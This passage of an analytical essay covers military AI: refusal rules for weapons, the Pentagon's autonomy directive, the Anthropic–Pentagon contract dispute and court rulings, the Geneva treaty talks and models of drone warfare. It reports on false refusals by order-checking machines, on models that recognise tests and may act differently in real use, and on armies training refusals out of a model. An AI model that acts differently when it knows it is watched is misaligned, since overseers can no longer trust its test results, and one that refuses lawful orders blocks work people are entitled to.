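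Critics can point out that the law often requires judgement. Whether the captain may attack the building depends on how many civilians are inside, how much military advantage the captain expects and what else could stop the shooting. Lawyers disagree about such cases even when they have months to study them. An enemy could also exploit a cautious machine by playing recordings of children in every building.

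False refusals are a practical obstacle too. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a machine refuses 90 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse 9 of the 10 unlawful ones and about 100 lawful ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and commanders would soon ask engineers to remove the machine's ability to refuse.

A narrower rule would work better. The machine could refuse outright only in clear cases, such as an order to shoot people who have surrendered, and ask a second officer to confirm doubtful orders. If it refused five of the ten unlawful orders and only one lawful order, five of its six refusals would be justified. The second officer would have to catch the other five unlawful orders. This rule resembles what armies already ask of soldiers, and it would have stopped the captain's order to take no prisoners.

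Training such a machine would raise the problem of the grader again. OpenAI reports that a model may recognise that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions, when it should refuse them. Such a model could fail the test and still refuse in real use, or pass the test and obey in real use. Training it to refuse in more tests might teach it to respect the law, or might only teach it to recognise when it is being tested on the law.

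Even if the training succeeded, an army could later remove the refusals, much as EdgeRunner did with its model. Lawmakers who wanted machines to obey the law would need inspectors with access to the copies running in the robots, since an army could otherwise show the inspectors a different version that still refused.

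## Rules, contracts and treaties that limit automation

An army with the right expertise can train away a model's refusals, so a lasting limit on automation has to come from people and institutions. Armies currently face three such limits: their own government's rules, their contracts with AI suppliers, and international law.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy that defines autonomous weapons, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon reaches the forces, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Lawyers separately check that the weapon complies with the law of war.

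Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for new instructions.

Many systems never go through the senior review, as these examples show.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives on a truck its pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
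| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends people on board against objects |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank | Yes, twice | It selects its own targets |
| The same drone, altered to attack infantry | Yes, twice more | Its targets differ substantially from those approved |

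The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the designers intend. A drone with all the hardware it needs to choose targets can still avoid review if none of its modes is meant to choose them. Adding such a mode later would require approval.

Retraining is harder to regulate. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Small weekly updates may never trigger a new review, even if together they change the model a great deal.

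CSIS described the review under the 2012 version of the directive as "incredibly rigorous". But the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver is therefore available in wartime, when armies most want new weapons and the review matters most.

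### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version defines an appropriate level. An officer can exercise judgement by examining each target for ten minutes, or by deciding that a forest contains only enemy soldiers and releasing 100 drones over it.

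The rule is vague for good reason, because it has to cover very different weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make a ship's missile defence useless, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be far too loose for a drone over a town. The vagueness also means that an outsider can rarely show that anyone has broken the rule.

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a subsection that included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In June, the White House ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to update the directive. The directive is a department policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

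China has proposed only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, although its stated policy sounds stricter than America's. In 2018 it told the United Nations talks that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which its position paper described as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. Almost any drone that can be switched off would fall outside that description. In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones along similar lines.

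Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. That position would not rule out the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has the clearest rule of the three because it requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an attack. However, its former defence minister has acknowledged tests of systems that select their own targets.

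### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Suppliers can also set limits through contracts. The most important test so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military used for intelligence and planning. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

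For a time the Pentagon accepted this. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

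Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's leading AI systems too unreliable to power them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. A more reliable model could therefore remove much of his objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to mass surveillance.

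The dispute came to a head within a week:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused. He pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.
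- **27 February:** President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

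The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who sets the limits, not over a planned weapon. The word "lawful" matters because the law permits a good deal. Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons either, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than the law on both points.

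Other suppliers were more willing. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed this in a leaked memo as "safety theater". The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok to its portal. If it followed its own January rule, the contracts it has signed since then contain the "any lawful use" clause. A company that accepted the clause could still build technical safeguards into its model, but it could not forbid a lawful use by contract.

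### Whether a supplier that can change its models is a risk

The Pentagon based the designation on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. That objection would be serious if Claude were running air defences, because a commander with missiles approaching would have no time to call Anthropic.

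The claim about sudden interference is much weaker. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

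According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court that heard Anthropic's other case relied on the slower influence Anthropic has through training each new version of Claude. The court held that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An army can keep an old model that it has tested, but it will fall behind an enemy with newer ones. If it upgrades, it accepts whatever the supplier has trained into the new version. Tests might miss a model that quietly gives worse advice about certain targets, though they would probably catch one that openly refuses to plan air strikes.

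This risk is real, but it applies to every supplier of large models, including those that accept any lawful use. It is a reason to buy from several companies and test each new version thoroughly. It justifies excluding one company only if that company is more likely than the others to misuse its influence.

Supporters of the designation think an open refusal is evidence of that. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that uncertainty arises when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Opponents argue that a company that states its limits in a contract is less likely to surprise its customer than one that agrees to everything. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms and could buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier.

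### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use |
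| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Separate designation upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts applied different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. It said the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges had called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

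The two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, which decides whether it violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that officials kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The appeals court could point out that Hegseth set a deadline for agreeing to a contract term and acted when it passed. Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from the company, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

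Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat". If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks being treated as a security threat as well as losing the contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November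 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### What the law of war already requires

International law applies to autonomous weapons even without a special treaty. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must attack only military targets, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

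These duties fall on people, who may find them hard to meet when a weapon acts long after their last decision. Suppose a commander checks a valley at noon, finds no civilians and sends a drone to spend an hour searching it for armoured vehicles to attack. At 12:40 a family drives in on a tractor. The drone's crew can call off the attack if it has a data link, but otherwise the commander's judgement at noon has to account for civilians who might arrive during the hour.

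States that want a treaty say the law should specify how long and over what area a commander's judgement about an attack can hold. Opponents can reply that existing law already covers this, because a commander who cannot foresee who will enter a valley should not send a drone there. That is sound in principle, but without agreed limits two commanders could reach opposite conclusions about the same valley. If one of them attacked, a court would have to decide afterwards whether that commander had been reasonable.

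### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Before their conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

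About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The delegates reached agreement after four in the morning on 21 November.

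The delegates agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thoeni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The delegates must also work out which weapons existing law already forbids and which they should only regulate.

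Thoeni called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". It is a step forward because the governments now have a mandate to write a text and a deadline for finishing it. But the countries that resisted binding rules in November will be able to block them in 2028 as well.

Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent but would not bind either country. A threat can also weaken a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban.

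Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Two drones could differ only in a line of code that requires an operator's approval, and an army could change that line after the inspectors left.

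Investigators may have more success after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists said they had read a drone's target categories from its unencrypted memory. A treaty could require armies to keep such records and let investigators read them. An army hiding a violation would probably encrypt the memory or have the drone erase it. But a missing record would be suspicious if the treaty required one.

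### What the public in nine countries accepts

Voters could make it harder for governments to loosen their rules. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Jungherr and colleagues, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

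The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People in every country preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point measure went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. People with moral objections to autonomous killing were less likely to support the fully autonomous system, but those objections had almost no connection with support for military AI overall.

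These results suggest that governments would meet little public resistance to targeting software and somewhat more to weapons that select their own targets. The survey may overstate tolerance of such weapons because it described a defensive system rather than drones that hunt people. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of the technology.

### Which limits have changed what armies use

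Suppliers' refusals have affected which company's software the Pentagon uses more than what that software does. Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven, and other models later replaced Claude. Replacing Claude took time, and the military reportedly still used it about a month after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing it. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a use, but can prevent it only if every other capable supplier also refuses. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's terms stopped a particular weapon, and language models were not close to guiding one.

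International law has had a broader but less visible effect, because armies write its requirements into their own rules and weapon reviews. The talks in Geneva have not yet removed any autonomous weapon from use.

Governments' own rules have the clearest record of limiting automation. American commanders tightened the rules for Patriot crews after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003 and kept similar limits for at least 14 years. In Ukraine, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants the government to change its ban on fully autonomous attacks, but says his company has not repeated its test near Chasiv Yar. This suggests that the ban has some effect. Technical limits may explain part of the company's restraint, since software that chooses targets is still less reliable than software that follows a target chosen by a pilot. As that gap narrows, the ban will matter more, and Ukraine's generals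 will have a stronger reason to ask the government to lift it.

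## Whether automated forces could dominate other armies

Generals have a reason to want looser limits if they expect automated forces to defeat forces that rely on soldiers. Some researchers think the first country to fully automate its military could become too strong for any other to resist. That forecast combines three achievements that an army can reach separately.

An army wins a battle when it destroys or drives off the force in front of it. It holds territory when it can stay, bring up supplies and stop the enemy from coming back. Its dominance is uncontestable only if nobody could resist it without unbearable losses. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then fought insurgents in Iraq for years. A force that could beat any army in the field would still face its enemies' nuclear weapons.

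### When numbers beat quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Lanchester's square law describes a fight in which every unit can attack any enemy unit. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on the two sides. Let *a* be the number of enemy units that one of A's units destroys in an hour, and *b* the same for one of B's. Side A then loses *bB* units an hour and side B loses *aA*. If they fight until one side has nothing left, the winner is the side with the larger number in this comparison:

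**aA² against bB²**

Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

The linear law covers fights in which a larger force gains less from its size. In a narrow pass, soldiers may have to fight one against one, however many wait behind them. Gunners who cannot see their targets may shell a whole wood, and the more soldiers the enemy has in it, the more the shells hit. The comparison is then:

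**aA against bB**

Here *a* ÷ *b* is the number of units that side B loses for each one that side A loses.

Suppose 1,000 units of quality 4 meet 3,000 cheap machines of quality 1.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 better units | 4 × 1,000² = 4 million | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |
| 3,000 cheap machines | 1 × 3,000² = 9 million | 1 × 3,000 = 3,000 |
| Winner | The machines, with about 2,236 left | The better units, with 250 left |
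| Machines needed for a draw | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The difference between the two sides' strengths determines how many units survive. Under the square law, the difference is 5 million, and its square root gives about 2,236 survivors. Under the linear law, the difference is 1,000, so 250 units of quality 4 survive.

Reusable armed drones over open country nearly meet the conditions for the square law if they share what they see and can switch targets. The linear law fits better if the drones must find hidden soldiers one at a time, or if buildings and jamming let only a few attack at once while most of the others wait. Neither law quite fits an FPV drone, because it destroys itself when it hits.

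### Why a drone behaves like a missile

Colonel Erik Davis of the US Army, or Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that attack drones are closer to missiles than to tanks or guns. Missiles arrive in salvos, and the defender can shoot some of them down. The US Navy captain Wayne Hughes devised a model for such fights between warships. In simplified form:

**units lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable one unit**

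A hypothetical force of 100 vehicles, each able to shoot down two drones per attack, would stop 200 drones that arrived together. If each drone that got through disabled a different vehicle, 250 drones would disable 50 vehicles and 300 would disable all 100. But if those 300 arrived in three groups of 100 and the defenders could reload in between, every vehicle would survive. A modest advantage in numbers can therefore decide a battle or achieve nothing, depending on timing.

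In the model, whoever strikes first also has an advantage. Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one with an unanswered salvo. The 3,000 machines in the earlier example would be of little use if the enemy struck while they were all in one depot. Davis calculates that an operator flying one drone at a time could attack an approaching Abrams tank six times before the tank was close enough to shoot back.

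He concludes that both models apply, but at different times. While the enemy's drones and sensors are working, a commander should scatter the force, because a concentrated force attracts attack. After suppressing them, the commander should concentrate the force to take the objective, in line with Lanchester's square law. The force should then scatter again, because a company that stays together on captured ground may be destroyed after winning the assault.

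### Shooting down cheap drones

An attacker can also win by making defence too expensive. In September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and several NATO members sent aircraft in response. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) notes that stopping the drones cost far more than the drones themselves. He asks what those countries would do if attacking drones outnumbered their aircraft ten to one.

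Davis makes a more extreme comparison between an American SM-3 interceptor, which costs over $15 million, and a Houthi drone, which costs $2,000 to $20,000. The interceptor costs at least 750 times as much, but it is designed for ballistic missiles, so the comparison exaggerates the usual cost of stopping a drone. Cost per hit is a fairer measure. If a $2,000 interceptor drone succeeded half the time, each drone destroyed would cost $4,000. That would be a good trade against the Hornet, which CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* describes as a $6,000 attack drone with a range of up to 150 kilometres, but a poor one against a $500 FPV drone.

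Jamming costs less per drone, but it leaves gaps. In 2023 FPV drones mainly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. According to Molloy, the drones have since spread to frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Ukraine lacks the equipment to jam that whole range everywhere along the front. A jammer's signal can also reveal its position. Lasers need so much power that armies can use them only at fixed sites or on large ships.

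Defending drones must be numerous as well as cheap. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 attacking drones with longer-range weapons than the drones defending a valuable target. A simple version of the model suggested that 21 defenders would be enough. But in that version, losses during the fight did not change how the swarms moved, so destroyed drones could still influence the battle. Two versions that corrected this required about 52 and 65 defenders, more than twice as many.

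Fried (2025) points out in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that such defences are a reason to doubt that attack drones will stay dominant. They are less reassuring for an army that has not automated, because the cheapest interceptors are themselves drones. An army therefore needs many machines for defence as well as attack.

### Why the front in Ukraine barely moves

Ukraine and Russia both have enormous numbers of drones, but neither can advance quickly. CSIS calculates that their main offensives in the first half of 2026 gained 50 to 90 metres a day, about the pace of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. In the opening weeks of the 2022 invasion, forces moved 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. Drones, mines and artillery now make movement dangerous across a zone 20 to 40 kilometres deep. An army advancing 90 metres a day would need more than seven months to cross 20 kilometres.

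The stalemate continued into autumn 2026. In October, Russia lost 27 square kilometres more than it gained, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, that is an average shift of 27 metres. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting high Russian losses, counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, the highest monthly figure of the war. In the last week of November, Russia again had a small net loss of territory while Ukraine made no gains, according to Jomini of the West's *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026).

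Inflicting more casualties than it suffers has not let Ukraine retake much land. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian casualty in early 2026, up from two or three for much of the war, largely because of Ukrainian drones. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold ground, seal borders or protect a population. "Irrelevant" goes too far, since drones can stop an enemy from taking ground, but an army still needs infantry to hold it.

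The slow front is a reason not to expect easy conquest, but both sides in this war have similar weapons, so it is little evidence about a war between a heavily automated army and one without drones. The Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov, whose views appear in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025), considers deep armoured breakthroughs impossible until one side gains absolute drone superiority over the battlefield and the rear. Whether automated forces could dominate therefore depends on whether rivals stay roughly level or one gains a lead large enough to create the superiority Pukhov describes. Neither army in this war has come near such a lead.

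### Whether drones have transformed war

Scholars also disagree about how much drones have changed war. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, sees a revolution in military affairs, a change so deep that armies that keep their old methods cannot compete. After the 1991 Gulf War, Western armies bought small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons. Cheap drones are accurate too, but armies can buy them in large numbers, which he calls "affordable precise mass". Small drones can also keep attacking near the ground while an air force controls the upper air.

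He reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. If so, they cause 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the force. But this comparison doesn't account for the contribution of the soldiers who hold the line in front of the drone crews or those who bring the crews supplies.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), the sceptics' main study, tested three common claims against evidence from the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. The claims were that drones favour the attacker because they evade air defences, that they help weak states catch up with strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. The evidence supported none of them. Air defences and jamming could stop drones, which also needed skilled crews and expensive supporting equipment. Troops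 who knew how to hide could still survive and fight.

The study covered drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off and fly for many hours at medium altitude. An air-defence missile is a sensible weapon against one of those but not against the $500 FPV drones used in Ukraine, so the findings do not transfer directly to that war. However, the war clearly involves the same contest, in which one side hides and the other searches.

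Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, reached a similar conclusion about the first 18 months of the war in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone, counting replacements, and few people called the tank obsolete then. Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as part of a long, steady trend and argued that new weapons had a limited effect because soldiers adapt by spreading out, digging in and hiding.

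Biddle's figure of eight casualties per 100 shells comes from a time when artillery was the main killer. It needs updating because drones caused about 80 percent of battlefield casualties by 2026, according to Molloy. If Russia loses 32,000 soldiers a month, the middle of CSIS's range for early 2026, drones account for about 25,600 of them. Ukraine used at least 200,000 drones a month in 2025, which would mean about 13 casualties per 100 drones. If it uses all 7 million drones that it plans to build in 2026, the figure falls to about four. Some of these drones only scout or carry supplies, and others attack vehicles. Even so, these figures are close enough to Biddle's to suggest that the drone's advantage comes more from its low price, its range and the ease of making millions than from killing more per shot.

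Scattering to avoid drones also has drawbacks, because soldiers can survive this way and still be unable to win. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that a company can cover its own movements with gunfire and jammers, but six soldiers 400 metres from the nearest friendly unit have little protection from drones. If they creep forward for hours, they may give the enemy more chances to attack than a quick assault would.

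When only about a dozen states had armed drones, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that the drones would rarely be "winning weapons", because air defences could shoot them down. In a 2024 essay, Horowitz described a new era of "precise mass", in which cheap technology makes accurate weapons available in large numbers. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one concerned a few large aircraft rather than masses of cheap weapons.

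A revolution in warfare would not necessarily let one country dominate. If precise weapons are cheap and easy to make, many countries will have them, so Horowitz's and Zagorodnyuk's argument suggests wider competition. Calcara and colleagues' finding that drones need costly support makes dominance more plausible in one respect, because only rich states can afford that support.

### What a lead is worth

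The forecast of uncontestable dominance depends on how fast a leader's forces grow. If two countries start from the same size and grow at the same steady rate, but one starts earlier, their forces differ by this ratio:

**leader's force ÷ follower's force = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)**

| Lead | Output doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
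| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

Under the square law, a country outnumbered 16 to 1 would need machines 256 times as good to fight to a draw. The size of each country's industry matters too. If output doubled every year, a follower with three times the leader's factories would still have 1.5 times the leader's force despite a 12-month delay. If output doubled every three months, the leader would have more than five times the follower's force.

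Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2024 the country was making nearly 2 million. Small Wars Journal reports that it made 4 million in 2025 and planned to make 7 million in 2026.

| Period | Yearly output | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 5,000 to about 2 million | Just under 3 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | About 2 million to 4 million | About 12 months |
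| 2025 to 2026, planned | 4 million to 7 million | About 15 months |

Ukraine's drone output rose 400-fold in two years, but the fastest growth came from a tiny base, and people did the work with parts that the world's electronics industry already made. A lack of money has also limited output, which Molloy writes could reach 20 million a year with enough foreign funding. The increase did not let Ukraine dominate, because Russia expanded too and now sends almost 1,000 long-range drones in some nightly attacks.

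### The case for a runaway lead

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, expects machines to remove the limits that slow economic growth. His argument in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* assumes that AI and robots can do everything the most productive people do. Robots could then build factories, which would build more robots, and the whole machine economy might copy itself every few months. A country that stayed out of this growth could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as its own. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or two and a half years at one every three months.

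An automated army could grow and replace its losses as fast as factories could build machines, whereas a human army is limited by recruitment. Russia's casualties in early 2026 exceeded its roughly 27,000 recruits a month, so its army was probably shrinking. Training would also cost less, because an army must train each new pilot but can copy its best software to every drone.

Shulman's argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Japan produces more than Singapore mainly because it has many more people doing similar work, and he expects a larger population of robots to produce more for the same reason. Some object that computers have not yet accelerated economic growth. He replies that they still do only a small share of the economy's tasks. In the past, doubling the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects each doubling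 of computing power to come closer to doubling revenue as AI learns to replace workers, and observers could measure that change before any robot army exists.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of the institute Forethought, calls this growth an "industrial explosion" and divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows.

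Each side of the dispute relies on premises that the other rejects.

| Believers in dominance need | Sceptics need |
|---|---|
| Armies can add machines without adding many people | Operators and mechanics remain the limit |
| Copied software keeps working as the enemy adapts | The enemy finds a flaw that every copy shares |
| Robots can make nearly every part of new robots | At least one essential part stays scarce |
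| Rivals cannot catch up before the leader uses its lead | Rivals copy or steal the system within months |
| The leader can stop almost every nuclear warhead | A few warheads would still get through |

### People, parts and copying

Automation has not yet removed armies' need for recruits. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, cited by the Irregular Warfare Center, said Russia planned to have 165,000 people in its Unmanned Systems Forces by the end of 2026. Davis quotes the researcher Jack Watling's finding that automation does not produce leaner land forces. Robots that loaded, repaired and recovered other machines would remove this need, but neither army in Ukraine has them in significant numbers.

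The supply of parts is a second obstacle. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, warns that Ukraine's production relies heavily on China, which dominates the supply of sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. Ukrainian companies are replacing Chinese parts with their own, but advanced chips are much harder to replace than frames or propellers. A robot factory that made everything except chips could grow only as fast as its chip supply. But China could keep scarce parts for itself, so a shortage that slowed its rivals might increase its lead.

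Mines and power stations also take time to build. If a new mine takes three years to open, robots cannot use its metal to win a race that lasts one year. They would depend on existing mines, stockpiles and scrap. Once there were more robots, they could open many mines at once, so slow construction would delay an industrial explosion but not rule it out.

Rivals have copied simpler advances quickly. Davis reports that Russia and Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. A side with a 12-week lead would have only 17 percent more force if output doubles every year, and 90 percent more if it doubles every three months. Armed drones have also spread widely. Molloy counts three countries with them in 2010, more than 40 by 2024 and 118 today.

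The rapid copying of drones is a poor guide to how fast a rival could copy a whole automated industry. A radio trick is much easier to copy than a chip factory, and most of those 118 countries could not fight a war like Ukraine's. Software is the exception, because a rival that stole the leader's best model could put the same skill in every machine it already had.

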